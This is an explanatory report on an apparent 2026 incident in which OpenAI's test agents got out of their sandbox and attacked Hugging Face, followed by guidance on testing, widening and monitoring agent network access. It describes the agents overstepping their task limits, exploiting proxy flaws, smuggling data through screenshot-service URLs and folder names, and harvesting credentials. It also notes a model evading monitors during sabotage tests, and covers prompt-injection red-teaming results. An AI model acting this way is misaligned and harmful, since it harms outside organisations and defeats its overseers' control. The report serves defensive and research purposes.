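Some commentators blamed OpenAI's engineering. The computer scientist Newport argued that the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness" and that there was no rogue agent, because these test systems are meant to get around internet restrictions and hack servers. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI had no need to give the agents a caching proxy. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings after earlier tests about a possible breakaway hacking incident.

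Some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. One of them, the social scientist Hannes Cools, said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the AI had followed its instructions, according to Governance Intelligence. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent hadn't really run amok. Schneier asked why the US wasn't charging OpenAI under its computer fraud law, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

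The evidence published in August contradicts the claim that the agents were simply following instructions. Their instructions limited them to one vulnerability in one target, and many of them recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. Although the test was of hacking skills, attacking an outside company was not part of it.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The speed at which OpenAI's agents found new routes supports this view. Between June 26 and July 13, they exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) concluded that, without additional guardrails, the best models will find an exploit if one exists.

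SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods weren't, so the old advice about isolating code and limiting credentials still applies. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, made a similar point about the credentials the agents got for accounts on four services. He said that access was unprotected in several of those cases, and that such holes are now so easy to find that "an AI system can accidentally discover them".

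The engineering explanation better accounts for how the agents got out. OpenAI knew by May that agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and in July it restarted the tests with Artifactory still connected. If OpenAI had copied packages into the sandbox beforehand and removed Artifactory, the agents would probably have stayed offline, though some tasks might have lacked a package they needed.

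The models' behaviour better explains why fixing one flaw at a time didn't work. An ordinary program that can't reach a file reports an error and stops, but these agents kept looking for another route, shared what they found and were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. Removing a connection is therefore much safer than relying on a service to filter it, but it protects only against the routes the operator knows about.

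## What evidence justifies the next step?

Before widening an agent's access, an operator needs to know how likely a failure is at the new level and how much damage it could do. A clean record at the old level helps less than it seems to. For example, an agent that has only downloaded packages has read few web pages, so its record can't show how it would react to a hostile page.

### Attack tests

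The most direct measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. It depends heavily on who writes the attacks. A static test uses a fixed set of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker revises the attempts that fail against the defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence repeated the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model wouldn't forget it. Standard attacks on this defence rarely worked, but an automated search found attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time. One of these presented the malicious steps as a check that the agent had to complete before it could continue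 with the user's task.

The gap between static and adaptive attacks isn't always that large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rate of the most successful attack on each of several defences. On one small model, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

A low attack success rate may also just mean that the attacks are old. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark's fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so even a useless defence would look nearly perfect in that test.

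Averages can hide the failures that matter most. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run the attacker's script. The script attack succeeded often and could do far more damage. An operator deciding on network access should separately count the attacks that try to send data out.

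Another problem with testing whether an agent stays within its task is that the agent may behave better when it recognises a test, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Logs, audit mode and incident history

The log of refused requests is the easiest evidence to collect that an agent needs more access. The number of separate tasks that needed a site is more useful than the number of refusals, because one stuck agent can produce dozens of refusals, as Boundary-Bench showed. Someone also has to read a sample of the entries, because a hijacked agent trying to reach the attacker's server can leave the same kind of entry as an uncompromised agent looking for a manual.

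A log of blocked connections may show nothing suspicious only because nobody has attacked yet, and the same is true of a pilot without incidents. Traffic may also be leaving by a permitted route, as it did in the OpenAI incident, and the log wouldn't include it.

An operator can learn more from a lack of alerts by testing the monitoring with harmless planted attacks. If the monitoring catches nine out of ten, a month with no other alerts is decent evidence that few similar attacks took place, but it is very weak evidence if the monitoring catches only two.

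Before widening a policy, an operator can also use audit mode to record which refused requests the new policy would have allowed, while still enforcing the old one. This creates no new exposure and shows how many tasks the change might help. But the agent never receives the blocked pages, so the operator can't see which links it would have followed next or whether it would have obeyed a hostile instruction in them.

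Incident history misleads because successful attackers often hide what they did. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most of the scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. An operator who relied on users to report problems would miss these hidden attacks.

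### Testing the boundary and the way back

Some attacks will get past the model, so the operator also has to test the controls that don't depend on it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defence setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary application code checked each reply before the user received it. That check covered replies rather than network traffic, but an egress proxy also enforces its rules outside the model.

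*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tool calls from outside the model. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This is encouraging, but the adaptive result comes from only one hand-written attack, and a stronger attacker might do better.

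Boundary tests cover only the routes the testers thought of. A test of direct connections wouldn't have found the indirect path that OpenAI's agents used.

The operator should also test how quickly it can withdraw the new access. Dehghantanha recommends "fire drills", in which staff trigger a safe incident, such as a prompt that makes the agent loop forever, and time the automatic shutdown. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

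People will probably respond better in a drill they expect than in a real emergency. The drill should also test whether staff decide to stop the agent, which OpenAI's on-call staff didn't do after the June alert. Withdrawing access prevents later losses, but it can't bring back a file the agent has already sent.

### The arithmetic of rare successes

If a team runs n independent attacks, each with a true success rate of p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. When all n fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So after 300 attacks with no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is still about 1%.

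The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the true success rate for such attacks could still be about 2.3%.

A low success rate can also add up to a high risk over many attacks. If an agent meets n attacks and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 0.3% success rate and 1,000 attacks, that chance is about 95%. The table shows how much risk could remain after different numbers of clean tests, assuming the true success rate is at its upper bound.

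| Clean tests | Upper bound on success rate | At least one success in 100 attacks | At least one success in 1,000 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

The real risk may be much lower than these figures. But to rule out a breach risk above 5% over 1,000 attacks, a team would need nearly 60,000 tests without a breach, and few teams could think of that many different attacks. Limiting what a successful attack can reach is usually more practical than proving that none will succeed.

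The tests also have to be independent. If a team runs ten attacks 30 times each, and every run of an attack gives the same result, it has only done ten tests, and the upper bound is about 26% rather than 1%.

Repeated attempts on the same target aren't independent. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Some targets are probably much harder than others, so extra attempts help mainly against the easy ones. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the danger from someone who keeps retrying one target, though it can understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure.

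### Why test rates aren't field rates

The rate of real breaches depends on how often agents meet attacks as well as on how often those attacks work.

Suppose a company's 1,000 agents each read 50 web pages a day, one page in 100,000 contains an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed. The company should expect one successful attack about every 200 days. If attackers start targeting the product and the share of hostile pages rises a hundredfold, it should expect one every two days, even though the success rate measured in testing is still 1%.

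Tests can also give attackers unrealistic advantages. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. The researchers therefore treat the success rates, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as real-world frequencies. Outside the competition, an attacker might be able to build up an attack over several turns.

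A model with a low attack success rate per attempt can still be vulnerable on many tasks. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, but attackers still hijacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so attackers would probably have found more in a longer competition.

### One gate from start to finish

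Suppose 200 developers at a company use a coding agent that can reach only package registries. The company wants to add three documentation sites: Python's manual, Mozilla's web reference and the help pages for its database. The proxy will decrypt the agent's traffic and allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests.

The company sets its entry conditions before running any tests. The thresholds in this example are illustrative, and a company whose agents handle more sensitive data should choose stricter ones.

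| Evidence | Condition for starting a trial |
| --- | --- |
| Refused requests | At least 20 separate tasks in the past month needed one of the three sites |
| Attack tests | In 300 attacks, no fake secret leaves the sandbox, and the agent tries to send one no more than six times |
| Boundary tests | The manuals load, while uploads, redirects to unlisted sites and direct connections all fail |
| Incident history | Staff have explained every security alert from the past 90 days |
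| Reversal | In an unannounced drill, staff return every agent to registries only within ten minutes |

For the attack tests, the security team puts hostile instructions into copies of documentation pages and a fake password into each project. It spends a week improving its attacks on one set of coding tasks, then tries the best ones on 300 tasks it hasn't used before. CAISI split its tasks in a similar way. The team uses many kinds of attack so the 300 tests don't all depend on the same trick.

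The test separately counts the model's attempts to send the password, which show how well it resists, and the passwords that leave, which show how well the whole system works. A request that puts the password in the address of a documentation page counts as a leak, even if the attacker probably couldn't read that site's logs.

If one password leaks in 300 tests, the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The team should find the cause, fix it and test again with new attacks. It shouldn't just repeat the test until it passes, because each repeat adds another chance to pass by luck. If the true leak rate is 1%, a batch of 300 tests has only a 5% chance of producing no leaks, but the chance that at least one of five batches produces none is about 23%.

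Once the agent meets all the conditions, 20 developers get access to the documentation sites for four weeks. They work on projects without customer data and complete about 2,000 tasks. The other 180 keep the old access, so the company can compare the two groups to check whether the documentation helps.

The trial is much weaker evidence about security. Even with no incidents in 2,000 tasks, the true rate could be 0.15%. When all 200 developers have access, they will complete about 20,000 tasks every four weeks, which would mean 30 incidents at that rate. The security team therefore plants ten harmless attacks during the trial, and the company won't expand access unless its monitoring catches at least nine.

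The company then waits two weeks before giving anyone else access, while the trial group keeps its own. This gives staff time to read the logs and to see whether any stolen credentials turn up elsewhere. If staff find no problems, the company extends access to 100 developers, and to everyone two weeks later.

The company also decides in advance what would reverse the step:

| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
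| A secret leaves the sandbox, or an agent reaches an unlisted site | Every agent returns to registries only, and staff replace any credentials it could have copied |
| The proxy blocks an attempt to send a secret | The session stops, and a third attempt in a week suspends the new access for everyone |
| A documentation site starts hosting comments from strangers | The proxy blocks that site until someone reviews it |
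| The company changes the agent's model or the proxy | The new version starts with registries only and has to pass the tests |

Software should carry out the first two responses without waiting for a person. Once staff have found and fixed the cause of a reversal, the four-week trial starts again.

### What developers and governments have published

Most published criteria for widening access require a judgement but set no numerical threshold. When OpenAI introduced its "Elevated Risk" labels in February 2026, it said it would remove a feature's label once security advances had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks for general use. OpenAI's newer help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, says only that the company "may" remove a label once it determines that the risks are "reasonably mitigated". Neither the announcement nor the help page gives an attack success rate, a required test or a deadline.

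The label also affects what OpenAI promises its customers, because labelled features are optional, early-access products that its standard warranties don't cover. Removing the label from Codex's network access, which is still OpenAI's main example, could therefore make the company more responsible for it.

OpenAI set clearer conditions for internal use of GPT-6 Astra. The system card describes alignment evaluations that could block the model's use, then a period of restricted deployment before Astra became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any work that didn't comply with its new safeguards. It doesn't appear to have published the pass mark for the evaluations or the length of the restricted period.

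These steps came partly from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger safeguards, but the threshold doesn't determine when an agent should get wider access.

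Anthropic said that its attack tests informed its decision to expand Claude in Chrome in November 2025, and warned that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. It doesn't seem to have published a rate that would have stopped the expansion.

In government guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to roll it back, but they don't specify a required success rate or number of tests. They also acknowledge that current security evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real conditions.

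Dehghantanha proposes rejecting a new version if its rate of unsafe actions rises by more than two percentage points on any route of attack, but suggests about 100 trials per route, which is too few to detect such a small change. If both versions act unsafely 5% of the time, two batches of 100 trials could easily differ by several points through chance. The rule also permits gradual decline if the team compares each version only with the previous one. Five updates that each raised the rate by two points would all pass.

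A success rate means little without the test that produced it, as Anthropic's differing results for Opus 4.5 showed, which is a good reason not to set one threshold for everyone. An operator can still choose a threshold for its own test before seeing the results. If it waits, pressure to release the product may influence what counts as good enough.

### Should a new model keep the old model's access?

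The case for letting a more capable model keep its predecessor's access is that newer models often resist attacks better. In OpenAI's tests, indirect prompt injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If users have to wait for the new model to get the same access, they spend longer with an older agent that is easier to hijack.

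OpenAI used the same automated attack system, GPT-Red, to train Astra and to run the injection test, so an attacker Astra wasn't trained against might succeed more often. Even at a success rate of 0.21% per attack, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attacks is about 88%.

A general rise in capability isn't good evidence of resistance to attacks. Across the 13 models in the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and attack success, which could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a science benchmark, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that testers found at least one successful attack on every model.

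Old attacks can also make a new model look safer than it is. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than the original. The strongest of those attacks succeeded against the upgrade 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for it, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

A model can improve in one way and get worse in another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark but slightly more misaligned overall in an automated audit. People can also interpret the same results differently. Anthropic emphasised that the earlier Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, while Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* emphasised that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections,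 and criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. An operator should therefore check the results for the kind of access it plans to give, rather than rely on a developer's summary.

The strongest reason to test the sandbox again is that a boundary that held against an older model may not hold against a more capable one that can find unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers ask it to sabotage a task. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, but a breach might be harder to detect.

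On balance, a new model should have to qualify for network access again, though it needn't repeat every step. The evidence that developers need the documentation sites still applies, and so does most of what staff learned from the drills. The operator has to rerun the attack tests, boundary tests and monitoring checks, using attacks written for the new model. The old model can keep working at its existing access level in the meantime, so users don't lose anything. If the old model turns out to be dangerously easy to hijack, the operator can narrow its access without waiting for the replacement.

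## How can monitoring keep up as connections multiply?

Monitoring can keep up only if software clears nearly all traffic and if access rules block the worst requests before anyone has to judge them. A company with a few thousand busy agents could generate ten million requests a day. At that volume, even a very accurate detector would raise more false alarms than a large team could check.

### What to record about each request

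Suppose a coding agent looks up a function in Python's online manual while fixing a bug. A useful record of the request would look something like this:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 14:03:22 UTC |
| Agent and session | Coding agent 17, session 4c2, with the model's version |
| Task | Fix bug 812 |
| Destination | docs.python.org, page /3/library/json.html |
| Method | GET |
| Size | 400 bytes sent, 38 kilobytes received |
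| Rule applied | Documentation sites, read-only |
| Outcome | Allowed, and the page loaded |
| Action that caused it | A `curl` command, run after a test failed |

The proxy can fill in most of these fields, although it has to decrypt the traffic to record the method and page. The task and the action come from the agent's harness. To connect the two sources, the operator can give each session its own proxy login. A shared login, like the one many of OpenAI's research jobs used, can't show which agent sent a request.

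A network log alone can't show why an agent made a request. In the July incident that OpenAI describes, one agent packed a small web page, including a script, into a very long web address, then asked a public screenshot service to open it. The service's browser ran the script, which fetched data from other sites, and the agent read the data from the resulting image. In a network log, this might look like someone taking a screenshot. Agents also passed messages to each other in folder names, which would look like ordinary file storage to anyone who didn't read the names.

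An action log has the opposite weakness. It can miss network requests, because one action can cause many of them. According to OpenAI, Codex can export a log of its tool calls that includes whether each approval came from the user or from a setting. But the entry for a finished tool call contains only a snippet of the output. If a poisoned package contacts an attacker's server during `npm install`, the action log may show only a successful install. The proxy's log would show the extra connection.

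Logging can also fail unnoticed. In November 2025 OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and left out a setting, so some customers' audit logs lost events. A second fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in log entries. It opened an incident only in February 2026, after customers reported the problem. An operator can guard against this by sending a harmless test request from each environment every few minutes and raising an alert if no record of it arrives.

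Codex's log export is off by default. It also needs its own network connection, so an operator who keeps the agent offline has to permit the address that collects the logs. That address accepts data from the sandbox, so outsiders shouldn't be able to read what arrives there.

### Ten million requests and ten attacks

Suppose ten of the company's ten million daily requests are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch about ten attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

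In general, if there are N requests, of which m are malicious, and the detector has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are real is

md / (md + (N − m)f).

On average, 9.9 of the roughly 10,010 alerts each day would be real, or about 0.1%. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 834 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time reviewers. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

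A second check can filter out many of the false alarms. Suppose it examines only the flagged requests, confirms 95% of the real attacks among them and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 109 alerts then remain, and nine of them are real.

Narrower access reduces the problem further. Suppose 95% of the requests are package downloads, and the company moves the packages to an internal mirror with no outside connection. Suppose it also limits the remaining requests to a short allowlist, which blocks eight of the ten attacks.

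| Setup | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Daily review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% | 834 hours |
| Two independent checks | 100 | 9.4 | 9% | 9 hours |
| Narrower access, one check | 500 | 2.0 | 0.4% | 42 hours |
| Narrower access, two checks | 5 | 1.9 | 27% | 35 minutes |

The last two rows have fewer attacks to flag because the proxy has already stopped the others.

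These gains depend on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second check wrongly confirms half of the false alarms, about 5,000 remain. A check on the size and destination of requests works well alongside one that compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions, because the two use different information. An unusual but legitimate job could still trigger both.

Every extra check also loses some real attacks. Two checks catch 94% of the attacks in this example, but adding three more like the second would reduce that to about 81%. The operator should therefore plant test attacks at the start of the process and count both how many the first detector flags and how many reach a person.

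Grouping alerts by session may not save much work. If each session makes 200 requests and false alarms are independent, a harmless session has an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In practice, false alarms probably cluster because one unusual task can trigger the same rule repeatedly, and in that case grouping helps a lot.

When real cases are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. SentiSense's *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network* reports that Anthropic discovered its models had broken into three organisations' systems only when it reviewed 141,006 test sessions. If each break-in took one session, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of sessions would have produced about 141 false alarms for three real cases.

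### Unusual traffic, decoys and sampling

The simplest detectors flag unusual amounts of traffic or unusual destinations. OpenAI now uses tools to detect intrusions, data theft and abnormal volumes on approved connections in its research environment. A limit on upload size can catch an agent that sends a whole database at once, but a hijacked agent can split the same data into thousands of small requests, so the operator also needs to track each session's total. A password is small enough to get past both checks.

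An unusual destination can be a clearer sign. Paubox reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed strange data transfers leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from and where it goes. The institute was testing models' hacking skills at the time. Few ordinary coding or office tasks need Tor, so an alert for it should produce few false alarms, far fewer than an alert for every new documentation site would.

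Decoy credentials are fake logins or keys that no task needs. An operator can leave one in a project folder and set an alert for any attempt to use it. This largely avoids the arithmetic above because harmless agents have almost no reason to touch the decoy. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. Such tripwires seem well suited to catching agents like the ones in July, which collected and tested logins they found. But a decoy can't expose an agent that steals data without using the fake login.

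Random sampling is almost useless for catching rare attacks. Suppose agents make ten million requests a day, ten of them malicious. If staff read a random 1,000 each day, they will find a malicious one about once every three years. Sampling is much better at measuring common problems. If 1% of requests break some minor rule, the same sample will contain about ten examples every day. The operator can also weight the sample, for instance by reading every first visit to a new site and very few package downloads.

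### AI models that review the logs

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies now commonly use a language model as a monitor alongside network monitoring. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The reasoning can reveal a purpose that the traffic doesn't. For example, many of the agents in July wrote that they were exceeding their instructions, which no network log would have shown.

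*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models on records of agents' work that people had already labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Most of the cases of hidden abilities were staged, so they may not resemble real ones.

A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for rare events. On Anthropic's 141,006 sessions, it would produce about 7,000 false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% rate, 3,000 false alarms would come from 60,000 innocent records, so that ratio would require misbehaviour to be thousands of times more common than one in a million. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating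 how often agents misbehave, but that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch almost every case.

The monitor may also be biased or refuse the task. The outside investigators of the July incident found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading without questioning it. In Hall and Thompson's study, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the records. Different instructions might have prevented these refusals, but an operator would want to know about them before an emergency.

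OpenAI arranges its monitors in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists them in this order:

1. Activation probes, which look for warning signs in the model's internal activity
2. A model that reviews the agent's behaviour
3. An investigative agent
4. An automated investigation
5. A response by people

The system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning focused mainly on employees' use of coding agents rather than research jobs.

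The error rate of OpenAI's monitoring system is hard to establish because nobody can count the cases that every monitor missed. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI couldn't yet measure these misses with confidence. At that time the system reviewed sessions only after they ended, so it couldn't have stopped a leak in progress. OpenAI now tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current traffic. These tests can measure how well the monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, but are much less informative about new kinds.

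Outside checks in late 2026 found gaps in this sort of monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system as it stood in July. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

OpenAI regards alignment as the main way to prevent a model from misbehaving, and monitoring as a way to see what the model is doing.

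### From an alert to a shutdown

After the July incident, OpenAI set new rules for alerts from the models that monitor its agents' reasoning:

- The system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning.
- The most serious alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment.
- If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.

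The pause rule addresses what went wrong in June, when staff investigated an alert and let the agents continue. Under the rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop the agents. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and a tool to halt all jobs of a particular type across the company.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length. But an incident is easier to catch when engineers have already studied it.

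The two half-hour limits together allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. An hour is short enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but an agent sending one megabyte a second could send 3.6 gigabytes in that time. Some responses therefore have to be automatic. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes a classifier that Anthropic added to its tests. If an agent seems to be trying to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier can block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

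Suppose an agent tries to log in with a decoy credential. A sensible automatic shutdown would go like this:

1. The proxy refuses the request and closes all of the session's connections, including tunnels that are already open.
2. The sandbox software freezes the agent's machine but doesn't delete it, so staff can examine it later.
3. The company's login system cancels every real credential that the agent could have copied.
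4. The control software pauses other agents that share storage with this one, in case they have received the same instructions or files.
5. A responder reads the network and action logs together and decides what can restart.

Closing the connections comes first because data can leave while the other steps are still running.

Automatic shutdown works badly with an imprecise detector. In the earlier example, ten million requests a day at 200 per session would mean 50,000 sessions, and stopping every session with a false alarm could end about 9,000 of them. Agents would lose hours of work, and staff would probably turn the system off. A full shutdown makes more sense for precise signals, such as a decoy or a known secret in an outgoing request. For a vaguer signal, the software could restrict the session to package registries and let the work continue while someone checks.

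### Privacy, storage and staff

A detailed traffic log contains sensitive data. Web addresses can contain search terms, customer names and passwords, and an agent's searches may reveal an employee's health problem or a planned takeover. Recording the agent's reasoning and the user's messages helps investigators but also increases the harm if someone steals the log.

Codex's export removes the text of users' prompts by default. OpenAI advises leaving prompts out unless company policy allows storing them, and treating tool inputs and outputs as sensitive too. It also recommends limits on who can read the logs and how long the company keeps them. One reasonable compromise is to keep full addresses for a few weeks, then reduce each record to the domain, size and outcome. However, an investigator who discovers a slow leak months later may then be unable to tell what the agent sent.

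The employee using the agent can do some of the monitoring. According to Berschadski, Chrome's agent writes a work log in the browser tab, so the employee can read its reasoning and step in. This kind of monitoring doesn't require sending every detail to a security team, but it helps only when someone is watching.

A model that reads the logs should be able to raise an alert and do very little else. The logs contain private data and text that attackers may have written, so an outside connection would complete Willison's "lethal trifecta" by giving attackers a way to get the data out.

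Storage costs depend mostly on whether the operator keeps the contents of requests. Ten million one-kilobyte records a day take up ten gigabytes, which is cheap to store. If the average request and reply together are one megabyte, keeping the full contents takes ten terabytes a day, or about 3.7 petabytes a year. The operator can avoid most of this storage by keeping full contents only for flagged sessions and a small random sample.

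Searching large logs after an incident is expensive. Hall and Thompson report that the outside investigators of the July incident spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reported that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate 50 petabytes of data, after notifying more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Few companies could afford that, which is a good reason to record the session and the triggering action from the start.

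Round-the-clock paging is also expensive. A week has 168 hours, so one post needs at least four full-time people, and more to cover holidays and illness. If each alert takes the full 30 minutes, that post can handle 48 a day. The 109 alerts left after two checks would need more than two posts, so an operator with a pause rule like OpenAI's has to reserve paging for the most serious alerts.

### Should access wait for reviewers?

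UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests took action against real people. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluations about two months later, once it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests.

Improving monitoring before widening access is the right order when monitoring is one of the main protections, as it is for an agent that holds private data and can reach the open web. If traffic grows tenfold and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the number of false alarms also grows tenfold. A company that widens access without improving its detectors or hiring more reviewers will accumulate alerts that nobody reads.

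The same rule should not apply to every step. Moving an agent from no network to a preloaded package mirror adds many requests but very little that a person needs to review, because the mirror has no outside connection. Making that step wait for more staff would delay useful work and do little for security.

A team under pressure can also quickly and easily reduce the number of unread alerts by making the detector less sensitive. Planted attacks are a better test of capacity, provided the company runs them at the alert volume it expects after widening access and counts an attack as caught only if staff or software stop it within a set time.

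If the backlog of alerts grows after access widens, the company should narrow access for the agents that produce most of the alerts. Raising the alert threshold would also shrink the backlog, but the same risky traffic would still leave the network.
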